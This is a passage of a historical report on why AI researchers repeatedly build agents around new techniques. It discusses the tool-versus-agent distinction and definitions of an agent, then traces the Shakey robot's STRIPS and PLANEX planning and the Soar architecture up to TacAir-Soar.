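# The repeated turn to agents in AI, from Shakey and Soar to computer-use agents

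## What an AI agent is, and what repeated agent-building could show

A route planner such as Google Maps takes a destination, scores the possible routes by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one for a person to follow. A self-driving car could calculate its route in the same way, but it also drives the route, adjusting its steering and braking as its cameras and radar detect what the other traffic does. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a system like the car an agent, and some call a system like the planner a tool.

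People have been building AI agents since the 1960s, using very different techniques. Early agents used logical planning, in which a program works out a sequence of steps that would reach a goal. Later ones used production rules (large collections of if-then rules), deep learning (neural networks with many layers, which learn from data) and, in the 2020s, language models, which learn to predict text. Each time, some people took a technique that could solve set problems, classify things or answer questions, and used it to control a robot, fly a simulated aircraft, play a game or operate a computer desktop. Whether this repetition is a real pattern depends a good deal on what counts as an agent.

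### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed a charity that worked on the dangers of very capable AI and complained that it neglected the distinction between tools and agents. In his account, both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions scored well, while an agent executes A.

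Google Maps is Karnofsky's main example of a tool. A user who dislikes the suggested route can ignore it or change the settings to get another. The post also lists Google Search, Siri, the chess program Rybka and Watson, IBM's question-answering system. Watson ran in "agent mode" on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could just as well have listed its top candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in most or all modern software and choose what the second step would be.

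Karnofsky's two-step description of an agent would include a program that works out one stock trade, places the order and stops without checking what the order did. The car also has to observe the results of its actions to choose the next ones, and the definition should include this. An **agent** is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action toward a goal and carries it out, with later choices depending on the results. This cycle is the agent loop. A **tool** returns an answer, score or suggestion and leaves a person or another program to choose and carry out actions.

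**Agentization** is building an agent around a technique that people first used to answer questions, classify, predict or solve set problems. Seth Herd's post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) introduced "agentized" to describe language models inside programs such as Auto-GPT, which split a goal into subtasks, work on them and check for progress. This report also applies the word to older techniques, since people had built agents around those too. The core technology is the technique that does the agent's main cognitive work, such as a theorem prover in early agents or a language model in recent ones.

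Many systems fall between a tool that displays a route and a self-driving car. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that a route planner exists so that drivers will follow it, and that when enough of them do, the traffic itself changes. If the drivers are counted as part of the system, it starts to look like an agent loop in which people carry out the actions. Karnofsky also allowed for gradual change. A tool might suggest what further data to collect, and its developers might remove human review of those suggestions one step at a time, once each step had proved reliable. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described routinely writing something that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. The commenter added that learning to do this without damage had taken long experience and many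 errors.

If the boundary is a matter of degree, one would like a scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose four, each running from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, with more weight on physical surroundings than on simulated ones. Goal complexity covers things like breaking a goal into subgoals and balancing them, and generality is the range of tasks. An AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades has much less efficacy than one that executes them, even if the advice is identical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems:

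| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tool use) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These scores are the two philosophers' judgments, not measurements, but they show why placing systems on a single scale from tool to agent would be misleading. AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on every other dimension. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 or 3 on every dimension, even though it could do nothing online or in the physical world unless a person acted on its output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that the same language model's profile may vary hugely with the tools and environment it is given.

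*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates the scales further by treating autonomy as a design decision. A developer can build an agent that can modify files or send messages and still make it wait for approval. A history of agents therefore has to record both what a system can do and what its developers let it do unsupervised.

### When everything is an agent

Most AI students have met a much broader definition. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the field's leading textbook (Russell and Norvig, 1995), defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors, such as motors or their software equivalents. The chapter counts a clock as a degenerate agent because it moves its hands without perceiving anything. A calculator's square-root function is also an agent, since it perceives keystrokes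 and acts by displaying a number. The chapter's list of agent types includes a medical diagnosis system, whose actions are questions, tests and treatments, and a program for satellite images, whose only action is to print a category. Another textbook chapter, *Agents Situated in Environments*, includes thermostats, diagnostic advisers that perceive and act through people, and even society itself.

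Google Maps is an agent under this definition because it takes in keystrokes and outputs a map. Every theorem prover, image classifier and chatbot is one too. The claim that people turn every AI technique into an agent would then be true of each technique as soon as someone ran a program that used it. The history of AI couldn't support the claim, because no possible history could count against it.

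Russell and Norvig offered the idea of an agent as a way of analysing systems, and explicitly not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. In a later edition of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, they concede that viewing a calculator as an agent would hardly help anyone understand it. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in a survey also titled *Intelligent Agents*, make a similar point with an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. One can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes people want it to, but this adds nothing because everybody already has a simpler description.

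Franklin and Graesser (1996) asked how agents differ from other programs in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, after finding that their explanations of agent research kept sounding like descriptions of ordinary software. They define an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts so as to affect what it senses later. A payroll program meets the broad definition because it takes input and produces output, but it fails theirs because its output does not normally change what it senses later, and it runs once and then sits idle until called again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as the user types might pass.

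A thermostat also meets Franklin and Graesser's definition, as they admit. They expected any definition of an agent to fail in borderline cases, because they thought only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries. The thermostat meets the definition given above as well, but this matters little for the historical question. It isn't a case of agentization, because nobody built it around an AI technique that had previously been used to answer questions.

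The diagnostic program is harder to classify. If it asks a doctor questions, each question changes what it receives next, which is a loop of sorts. It counts as a tool here because the doctor chooses and carries out the treatment. A different definition of an agent would produce a somewhat different list, so borderline cases deserve less weight.

A definition can also be too narrow. Wooldridge and Jennings describe a stronger notion, common among AI researchers at the time, in which builders conceive or implement an agent in terms of human mental states such as belief and intention. That would exclude most programs that learned to play video games by trial and error. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of commercial agents, requires at least three autonomous tool calls (uses of outside software without step-by-step instructions), write access to a computer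 and the ability to handle vague requests across related tasks. Only 30 of 95 candidates met its full criteria. These criteria are sensible for sorting the products of 2025, but they would exclude AlphaGo and most systems built before language models.

A system can run an agent loop without maximising one fixed utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is). *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) reviews five textbook agent designs, only one of which is defined by such a function.

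### Four explanations and five questions

Because some AI systems don't meet the definition of an agent, we can test the claim that people end up building goal-directed agents from whatever technique leads AI at a given time. The claim is not obviously true. In 2012, Karnofsky thought a tool should be the default picture of how human-level AI would work. When forum users revisited that forecast in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), one of them credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought people were now turning the new models into agents as fast as they could.

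Suppose the claim holds up. There are at least four explanations, and they have quite different implications for the next technique.

One possible explanation is **convergence pressure**, a force such as competition or better performance that would push AI systems toward agents whatever technique they started from. Gwern argues for a strong version, in which agents are both more economically competitive and more intelligent than tools. If this is right, people should build agents even when they know little about earlier ones, and agents should outcompete tools often enough to displace them.

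The rival explanation for why agents from different decades resemble each other is **inheritance**, in which people, ideas or funders carried the designs forward. A textbook could have helped spread them, and Franklin and Graesser report that 200 colleges and universities were using Russell and Norvig's in 1995. On this view, a run of seven agents may be closer to one long project than to seven independent discoveries. Botti complains that talk of "agentic AI" overlooks decades of research on autonomous agents. That would, if anything, count against inheritance, since people who don't know a tradition can't be copying it very directly.

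The resemblance might also be mostly verbal. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" could become a "noise" term if used loosely. A year later, Franklin and Graesser reviewed ten published definitions, found one that had almost nothing in common with the seven before it, and suspected that each was based on the examples its author had in mind. Use of the word has since surged again. According to Staufer and colleagues, more than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. Some of that increase must reflect new agents, and some is probably relabelling. If relabelling explains the pattern, the cases will have little mechanism in common despite sharing a name.

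Finally, the repeated turn to agents could partly reflect the **selective memory** of historians. Two surveys from 2026 differ on when agents enter the history of AI. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a succession of symbolic agents, reinforcement-learning agents (which learn by trial and error from rewards) and language-model agents. *Emergence of Agentic AI* places the AI agent in the 2020s and describes the symbolic AI of the 1950s to 1970s in terms of handwritten rules and logic programming. Wooldridge and Jennings, writing much closer to the events, found that mainstream AI researchers had given relatively little thought to building agents until the mid to late 1980s. Anyone who looks back for ancestors of today's agents will find some. Looking just as hard for successful systems that stayed tools would help check for this bias.

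More than one of these could be true. Competition might explain why companies keep paying for agents while inheritance explains why the agents look alike. To get anywhere with this, the same five questions have to go to every case:

1. What did the core technology do before anyone built an agent around it? If it was controlling something from the start, there was no agentization.
2. What did the builders add to make an agent? Karnofsky's account can make this sound like swapping one instruction for another, but a robot also needs cameras, motors and some way of noticing that a step has failed.
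3. Who set the goals, and who approved the actions? An agent that waits for permission at every step is close to a tool, whatever its builders called it.
4. How did the agent fare against rivals that were not agents? Convergence pressure predicts an advantage, at least eventually.
5. What survived? It might be the agent itself, a component that other people reused in tools, or only the researchers and their ideas.

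The fourth and fifth questions probably matter most, because the claim as worded covers any agent that was built, whether or not it succeeded. A funded agent that lost to simpler software and left behind one useful algorithm would still count. It would be fairly good evidence that people like to build agents, but poor evidence of a pressure toward them.

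## Shakey: logical planning put in control of a robot, 1966–1972

Shakey was a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit laboratory in Menlo Park, California, built and programmed between 1966 and 1972. A person could type an instruction in English, such as one to block a doorway with a certain box, and the robot would plan a series of actions, carry them out and change the plan if something got in the way. In *Shakey*, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) call it the first mobile, intelligent robot, though two of them had led the project.

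### Theorem provers before the robot

AI's first successes, between 1956 and 1966, were programs that proved theorems in logic and geometry or solved calculus problems. People had already stated these problems in symbols. The programs relied on heuristic search, which means trying possible steps toward a solution and using rules of thumb to decide which to try first. They were tools, since they printed a proof or an answer and stopped.

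Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver used a form of heuristic search called means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal and picked an operation that would reduce the difference. If that operation wasn't possible yet, making it possible became the next subgoal. Other researchers pursued theorem proving, in which a program derives conclusions from facts stated in formal logic. Cordell Green used a theorem prover to answer questions and then extended the method to planning.

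*Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (Raphael, 1972) illustrates Green's method with a robot at position A and an open window at position B. The program has to prove that there is a state of the world in which the window is closed. The proof contains a plan, because the state it finds is the one that results from going from A to B and then shutting the window. But the program also has to prove that the window is still open when the robot arrives, which requires the extra axiom that moving around leaves open windows open. A realistic world would need a huge number of these axioms. This is one form of the frame problem, the difficulty of representing everything that an action does not change.

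SRI used Green's method in the first complete version of Shakey, in 1969. This counts as agentization because theorem proving and means-ends analysis were older than the robot, but the team wanted an agent first and then looked for techniques that could control it. SRI proposed the robot in January 1965. Charles Rosen, who conceived the project, wanted a test bed that would combine planning, vision, learning and language in one system. The proposal also mentioned reconnaissance, and the sponsor was the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which went on to fund several other agents. In IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone*, Nils Nilsson, one of the project's leaders, recalls that someone had imagined dropping the robot on a road in China to count tanks.

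### The robot and its rooms

Shakey was an electronics rack on a platform three feet long and two feet wide, with a motor-driven wheel on each side. A television camera and a range-finder sat on top, in a head that could turn and tilt. Whisker-like sensors around the edge detected collisions. The robot had no arm, so it moved boxes with a push bar. Its computer was far too big for it to carry, so commands and pictures travelled by radio.

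*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes experiments in seven rooms with eight doors and several boxes about two feet high. The team had arranged these surroundings to suit the camera. According to the project reports collected in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), the objects were red, grey or white, the lighting nearly eliminated shadows, and a dark moulding marked where the light-coloured walls met the floor. The team had originally used black paint for contrast, but the range-finder needed more reflected light.

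The software had several layers. At the bottom, low-level actions such as ROLL, TURN and PAN operated the hardware, and the wheels stopped by reflex if a whisker touched something. Above these were intermediate-level actions, such as going to a place or pushing a box. Each was a table of conditions and actions. The program ran the first action whose condition was true and then went back to checking conditions. The table for going through a door worked roughly like this:

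| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| The robot is in front of the door, and the door is open | Go through |
| The robot is near the door, and the door is open | Line up with the doorway |
| The robot is near the door, but the door's status is unknown | Take a picture of the door |
| The door is closed | Give up and return to the calling program |
| None of the above | Navigate to a point near the door |

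Each table was a small agent loop that did no planning of the overall task. If the robot failed to line up properly, the second row still applied and the robot tried again, until a counter stopped the repeated attempts. The software also estimated how far the robot might be from its recorded position. When the estimate grew too large, a vision routine photographed a landmark, such as a door jamb, and corrected the recorded position.

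### How STRIPS made a plan

For the second version of Shakey, which SRI completed in 1971, Richard Fikes and Nilsson replaced Green's planner with STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) complained that Green's method mixed two searches, one for a sequence of actions and one for proofs about what is true in a given state. STRIPS separates them, using means-ends analysis to search for actions and a theorem prover only to answer questions about one state at a time.

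STRIPS stores a state of the world as a set of logical statements, called the world model. Each action that the robot can take has a matching operator with three parts:

- The **preconditions** must be provable from the model before the robot can take the action.
- The **delete list** contains statements that may no longer be true afterwards.
- The **add list** contains statements that become true.

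STRIPS deals with the frame problem by assuming that an action changes only what its description lists. Everything else in the model stays as it was, so nobody has to write an axiom saying that an open window stays open.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson work through a small example. The robot is in room R1, BOX1 is in room R2, and door D1 connects the two rooms. The goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS has two operators:

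| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU(door, from, to) | The robot is in *from*, and the door connects *from* and *to* | The robot's old location | The robot is in *to* |
| PUSHTHRU(box, door, from, to) | The robot and the box are in *from*, and the door connects *from* and *to* | The old locations of the robot and the box | The robot and the box are in *to* |

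Planning then goes as follows:

1. STRIPS tries to prove that there is a box in R1. The proof fails, but it could continue if the model contained INROOM(BOX1, R1).
2. PUSHTHRU can add that statement. Its preconditions become a subgoal, which is for the robot and BOX1 to be in the same room, with a door to R1.
3. BOX1 is in R2, and D1 leads from there to R1. The only missing statement is INROOM(ROBOT, R2), which GOTHRU can add.
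4. GOTHRU's preconditions are already true. STRIPS applies GOTHRU to the model, finds that PUSHTHRU's preconditions now hold, applies PUSHTHRU as well and proves the goal.

The search works backward from the goal until it reaches an action that is possible now, and then forward again. The robot hasn't moved yet. Only the model has changed:

| | Robot | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | INROOM(ROBOT, R1) | INROOM(BOX1, R2) |
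| After GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) | INROOM(ROBOT, R2) | INROOM(BOX1, R2) |
| After PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) | INROOM(ROBOT, R1) | INROOM(BOX1, R1) |

The other statements, such as the one that D1 connects R1 and R2, stay the same throughout. Real problems were harder. A typical model had about 160 statements, and several operators could look relevant at each step, so STRIPS had to search a tree of alternatives.

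### How PLANEX carried it out

A program that only prints a plan, such as "GOTHRU, then PUSHTHRU", is a tool rather than an agent. The 1969 version of Shakey converted its plans directly into calls to the movement routines and never checked whether the steps had worked. Raphael writes that a long plan had virtually no chance of succeeding this way, even if it was essentially correct, because one small inaccuracy could ruin every later step. Making a new plan after every action would have solved much of the problem, but the team thought this would take too many resources, so it wrote a supervising program, PLANEX, instead.

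PLANEX used a record called a triangle table, which shows why each step is in the plan. For every action, the table lists the statements that the action needs and whether they come from the initial model or from an earlier action. PLANEX can then work out what has to be true now for the rest of the plan to succeed from any given step. Fikes and his co-authors call each of these sets of statements a kernel. For the box example, the kernels amount to this:

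| Kernel | What has to be true | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | BOX1 is in R1 | Stop |
| 2 | The robot is in the same room as BOX1, and a door leads from there to R1 | Push BOX1 into R1 |
| 1 | The robot is in a room next to BOX1's room, which has a door to R1 | Go to BOX1's room |

After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the goal backward and acts on the first one that is true. If the robot loses contact with the box before getting it through the door, kernel 2 is still true, so PLANEX repeats the push. If BOX1 is already in R1, kernel 3 is true and PLANEX skips the remaining steps. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

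PLANEX could also swap one door or room for another. Before storing a plan, the system replaced specific names with variables wherever the plan's logic allowed. Some variables stayed unassigned during execution, so a blocked door did not necessarily require a new plan.

PLANEX turned the planner into an agent by making the result of one planned action affect the choice of the next. Peter Hart, another of the project's leaders, describes a "chasm" between planning for a physical robot and merely printing out a plan. PLANEX only partly closed it, because it checked the plan against the robot's model of the world rather than the world itself. It could respond to a failure only if the sensors had detected it and another routine had updated the model.

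### What Shakey did and where it failed

In October 1969 the team told Shakey to push a box off a platform, but the robot couldn't reach the box from the floor. According to *1967*, a page on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, Shakey found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up the ramp and pushed the box off.

Nilsson's collection describes two later tasks that tested whether Shakey could recover from surprises. In the first, Shakey had to travel to a room with a clock on the wall and use a box there to block one of the doors. The route led through a "mystery room" whose contents weren't in the model, and the experimenters put an extra box in front of the exit. A vision routine would find the obstacle, measure it and add it to the model as BOX3. PLANEX would find another version of the same plan that went through a neighbouring room. The second task was to move BOX3 away from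 the door, and STRIPS could reuse four steps of the saved plan to get there. The team wrote this description before running the experiments, which they later carried out and filmed.

Fikes and his co-authors also timed the planner on five problems, with and without the use of saved plans:

| Problem | Without saved plans | With saved plans |
|---|---|---|
| Push two boxes together, then enter the next room | 3 min 5 s | 3 min 5 s |
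| Enter a room, push two boxes together, go to a third room | 9 min 42 s | 3 min 54 s |
| Go through a second room and a closed door into a third | 7 min 3 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Enter a room and push three boxes together | 14 min 9 s | 4 min 37 s |
| Go through two rooms and a closed door to a fourth room, then push together two pairs of boxes | Not solved | 9 min 13 s |

These times include computation but not driving. The team chose the sequence to show how saved plans could help, so the savings are probably larger than they would be on unrelated problems. Two of the problems required opening a door, which Shakey had no real action for. In another series, the longest plan had 19 steps, for fetching three boxes from three different rooms and pushing them together.

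Fikes and colleagues give no success rate for the physical robot. Edward Feigenbaum, also a co-author of the 2017 retrospective, thinks Shakey probably travelled less than a kilometre in total. Raphael acknowledged that nothing but the robot moved in its world and that plans could not contain loops or branches. The system could not handle an instruction to go down the hall and take a picture through every open doorway, because that instruction doesn't describe a single end state.

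People set all of Shakey's goals but did not have to approve each action, and PLANEX could request help from a person at a teletype if it got stuck. Nobody asked whether an agent was better than a tool for any real job. The Computer History Museum, which displays the robot, says it was "not a practical tool" but advanced AI techniques.

### The end of the funding

The project ended in 1972. Hart says the team still had exciting ideas to pursue, but the funding climate had changed. Feigenbaum says DARPA had shifted its support from robotics toward knowledge-based systems and speech understanding.

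Nilsson recalls in *Consulting Systems* (2009) that the group chose equipment repair as a way to continue its planning and vision research while satisfying DARPA's interest in military applications. A computer would advise an apprentice on taking apart and reassembling a small air compressor. A planner would choose the next suggestion, and a camera would help track progress. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), Hart, Fikes and colleagues adopted this "computer-based consultant" as their goal. *Plan for a Computer-Based Consultant System* (Nilsson, Agin and colleagues, 1974) set out a five-year project to build it.

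The consultant would have kept something like an agent loop, with the apprentice carrying out the actions. The same group, under the same funder, went from building an agent to building a tool within a couple of years. Any pressure toward agents in 1972 was weaker than the change in DARPA's funding priorities.

### Brooks's criticism and the later robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the approach itself was wrong. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) and other papers, he attacked the practice of sensing the world, building an internal model, planning with the model and only then acting. Building a good model from sensor data is slow and error-prone, and the world may change before the plan is ready. Brooks argued that researchers had avoided these difficulties by simplifying the robots' surroundings. His own robots connected sensing to action much more directly,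 through layers that ran at the same time, so one layer might avoid obstacles while another made the robot explore. The robots needed no central model because they could sense the world again.

Shakey's record supports much of this criticism. Planning took minutes, nothing else in the rooms moved, and the team had chosen the paint and lighting to help the camera. But the criticism fits STRIPS better than it fits the layers below. The whisker reflexes worked without a plan, and the door table repeatedly selected an action based on current conditions, although, like STRIPS, it looked up those conditions in the model.

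To get a box off a platform, Shakey first had to fetch a ramp. It is hard to see how a robot that only reacted to its surroundings would do this without some representation of what the ramp was for. A designer could build in a reaction for ramps, but would need another for the next unfamiliar problem.

Many later robots combined planning with fast reactions. In the 1990s Nilsson and his students developed teleo-reactive programs, which resemble Shakey's condition tables but check their conditions continuously. An action runs only while its condition is the first true one on the list, so the robot can switch immediately when something changes. Kuipers and colleagues also mention layered control systems in a spacecraft and an autonomous underwater vehicle. Sebastian Thrun led the project that produced Stanley, the self-driving car that won DARPA's 2005 race across the Mojave Desert. He wrote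 that Stanley had "layers just like Shakey" in a message that appears in Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award* (2017). In some robots the upper layer is now a language model instead of a logical planner.

Brooks was on a 2015 panel that discussed Shakey's main contribution. According to Robohub, the consensus was that the whole system mattered most, because it was the first physical system that could perceive, reason and act. That view is compatible with thinking that STRIPS was a poor way to run a robot.

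### What spread without the robot

Shakey needed to find short routes around obstacles, and in 1968 Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published an algorithm for this called A*. It searches a network of points for the cheapest path to a goal. For each point *n* that it reaches, it calculates

*f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*

where *g(n)* is the cost of the path so far and *h(n)* is an estimate of the remaining cost, such as the straight-line distance. A* always continues from the point with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path it selects is guaranteed to be a cheapest one. The most prestigious journals rejected the paper. Hart suspects that their editors sent it to mathematicians, who saw little interest in theorems about finite networks.

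The STRIPS program did not last, but most modern planners still describe actions with its preconditions, add lists and delete lists, or something derived from them. One such planner organised production at an Australian brewery, and others control characters in video games. Hart and Richard Duda also improved the Hough transform, a method for finding lines in images that cars now use to warn drivers who are drifting out of their lane.

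Some of these techniques were later used in agents again. The Mars rover Curiosity, for example, plans its routes with a descendant of A*. Most map software also uses variants of A*, but usually to find routes for human drivers.

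## Soar: a theory of problem solving becomes a simulated pilot

Shakey's planner borrowed means-ends analysis from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver. Newell continued this line of research, which led in 1982 to Soar, a program he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. In its early years Soar solved puzzles and other set problems. In October 1997 a system built on it flew simulated American military aircraft for two days without a break.

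Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed design for memory, decision and learning meant to support intelligent behaviour across many tasks. A programmer supplies knowledge about a particular task, usually as if-then rules, and the architecture determines how the program uses it.

### From theorem proving to R1-Soar

*SOAR* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) traces the architecture from the Logic Theorist, a 1956 theorem-proving program, through the General Problem Solver and a general theory of human problem solving. Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which consists of possible states, such as arrangements of pieces on a board, and operators that turn one state into another. It stores its long-term knowledge as production rules and uses them to decide which operators to try.

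Early versions of Soar solved most of the standard toy problems in AI, including the Tower of Hanoi and tic-tac-toe. They also did some routine work, like finding a root of a quadratic equation. The largest test was R1-Soar, which covered about a quarter of what R1 could do. R1 was a system of about 3,300 rules that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Laird and colleagues thought this showed that they could extend R1-Soar to the rest of the job if the effort seemed worthwhile.

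None of these programs had an outside world to act in. Soar was a tool that changed symbols in its own memory until it reached a solution, which a person could then use or not. In 1987 its developers listed "interaction with external task environment" among the major aspects still missing. They said these gaps also showed Soar's intended scope, so they had an agent in mind well before anyone needed a simulated pilot.

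### The decision cycle

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the current version of Soar. Its working memory represents the current situation, including goals, intermediate results and sensor data. Rules test and change the contents of working memory. An operator can be an internal step, such as adding two numbers, or an external action, such as driving a robot forward.

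Many rule-based programs choose one matching rule at a time and run it. In Soar all the matching rules run in parallel, and the choice is between operators. Some rules propose an operator, others compare it with the alternatives, and others carry it out if Soar selects it. For a robot that is supposed to pick up a block, one cycle might go like this:

| Phase | What Soar does | Example |
|---|---|---|
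| Input | Adds new sensor data to working memory | The block is 20 inches ahead, with nothing in the way |
| Proposal and evaluation | Runs every matching rule until no more rules match | The block is too far away to pick up, so a rule proposes moving forward |
| Selection | Compares the proposed operators | Moving forward is the only proposal, so Soar selects it |
| Application | Runs the rules for the selected operator | A rule creates a command to move forward |
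| Output | Sends the command to the motors | The robot starts to move |

The cycle then returns to input. Soar selects an operator using preferences, which are statements that rules add about the proposed operators. A preference can mark an operator as acceptable, rejected, best or worst, or rank it above or below another. Newer versions also have numerical preferences, which Soar can adjust by reinforcement learning. The procedure that reads the preferences is the same for every task and contains no knowledge about robots or puzzles.

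### What happens when two operators tie

Soar reaches an impasse when its rules propose no operator, propose several without giving it a way to choose, or select one that no rule can carry out. It then creates a substate, a separate workspace in which the problem is to resolve the impasse. The same decision cycle runs there, and if it also reaches an impasse, Soar creates another substate below it.

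Laird and colleagues use the eight puzzle to illustrate this. It has eight numbered tiles and one empty space on a three-by-three board, and a move slides a neighbouring tile into the space. Suppose the board and the goal look like this:

| Current board | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2 8 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 1 6 4 | 8 □ 4 |
| □ 7 5 | 7 6 5 |

Only two moves are possible. The 1 can slide down, or the 7 can slide left. Suppose also that the programmer has supplied a scoring rule that gives a move 1 point if it puts a tile in its goal position and 0 otherwise.

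1. Rules propose both moves, but no rule compares them. This is a tie.
2. Soar creates a substate for choosing between the moves and tries each one on an internal copy of the board.
3. Sliding the 7 puts it in its goal position and scores 1. Sliding the 1 scores 0.
4. Soar creates a preference for sliding the 7. This breaks the tie, so Soar deletes the substate and makes the move.
5. A learning mechanism called chunking works backward from the new preference to the facts about the original situation that produced it. It makes these facts the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes the rule's action.

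The new rule would be roughly "if one proposed move puts a tile in its goal position and another doesn't, prefer the first." It wouldn't mention the positions of the other six tiles because they played no part in the reasoning. When Soar next has a choice of this kind, even on a different board, the rule supplies the preference immediately, so no tie occurs and Soar doesn't need to create a substate and search.

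Chunking saves the result of reasoning but doesn't improve it. Laird and colleagues had written a very similar rule by hand for another version of the puzzle, and they warned that it would sometimes choose a wrong move. A player may have to move a tile out of its goal position to make progress elsewhere. In 1987 Soar could also learn rules that were too general, and it had no way to recover from them. Laird writes that a later version of chunking makes each rule correct relative to the reasoning behind it, but bad reasoning can still produce a bad rule.

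### Connecting Soar to a changing world

Unlike the eight puzzle, a robot's surroundings can change while a program is choosing its next action. To control a robot, Soar therefore needed a camera, a way to send commands, and a way to detect when a decision no longer made sense.

Soar does this partly by withdrawing conclusions. If a rule proposes moving forward because the path is clear, Soar withdraws the proposal when an obstacle appears. Soar also rechecks the preferences after each round of rules that carries out an operator, and it can drop the operator if another has become preferable.

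Substates can end in the same way. In Laird's example, a robot building a tower has reached a tie over which block to move. If a person takes away all but one block, only one proposal is left, so the tie ends and Soar deletes the substate. The 1987 version already monitored all of its goals continuously, so it could abandon an evaluation halfway through if an early result settled the choice. The mechanism that stopped unnecessary search in a puzzle was therefore also useful for interrupting a robot.

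Other goals have to last while the world changes. If no rules directly carry out an operator such as "fetch", Soar keeps it selected and creates a substate for the smaller steps, such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up. If an action simply takes time, the agent usually waits. Motor commands must go through the top level so that reasoning there can monitor everything the agent does.

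Shakey needed PLANEX to supervise its stored plans. Soar can also plan, but it can act without a complete plan because it can use its rules to choose the next step on every cycle. Laird puts the decision time needed for real-time behaviour at around 50 milliseconds, which Soar can achieve even with millions of items in long-term memory. Shakey's planner often took minutes. This comparison slightly overstates Soar's advantage, since Soar ran on much faster computers and is quick only when it already has the right rules.

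A Soar agent can also respond to an impasse by asking a person for help. Huffman and Laird's *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes Instructo-Soar, which learned tasks from typed English in a robotic setting. When the instructor told it to push a green button, it had no procedure for this and asked for one. The instructor led it through the steps, including moving to a table and lowering the arm, and chunking turned the results into rules. The agent needed less help as it learned. But the instructor couldn't interrupt it with new advice, and because it asked only at an impasse, it wouldn't ask about a method that worked but was inefficient.

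Developers have since used Soar in more than 20 physical robots, by Laird's count. Its best-known agent had no body at all.

### TacAir-Soar and the 1997 exercise

The US military had been linking flight and vehicle simulators into networks so that people in different places could train in the same virtual battle. Plans for a large exercise in 1997 called for about 50,000 simulated vehicles and other units, but the budget allowed only about 1,000 human participants. Existing software could drive a vehicle from one point to another or engage an enemy, but it relied on human controllers for anything more complicated, and each controller needed about six months of training. People training against the automated opponents could also learn to recognise them and exploit their weaknesses.

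ARPA, which had paid for Shakey and supported the early work on Soar, wanted simulated forces that could act without human controllers. The University of Michigan and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began developing TacAir-Soar in 1992. It was meant to replace the pilots of fighters, bombers and other fixed-wing aircraft, and to behave enough like a human pilot that people would treat it as one.

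A separate simulator modelled each aircraft, including its movement, radar and weapons. TacAir-Soar received roughly the information a pilot would get in the cockpit, but as numbers and symbols. For example, the simulator supplied the altitude in feet, so TacAir-Soar did not have to read an altimeter from an image. It could set a speed or heading, adjust the radar, fire a missile or send a radio message.

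People set the mission in a briefing before take-off. A pilot might have to follow a leader and help defend an airfield, which gave it several goals at once. It had to keep its place in formation while watching for enemy aircraft, and might have to break off the patrol to attack. If its missiles missed, it had to get into position to try again. Nobody had to approve these actions as they happened, though commanders could send new orders by radio.

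The developers based the rules on military doctrine, other documents and interviews with experts. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, explains that the developers linked each behaviour's rules to these sources so that an expert could check where the behaviour came from.

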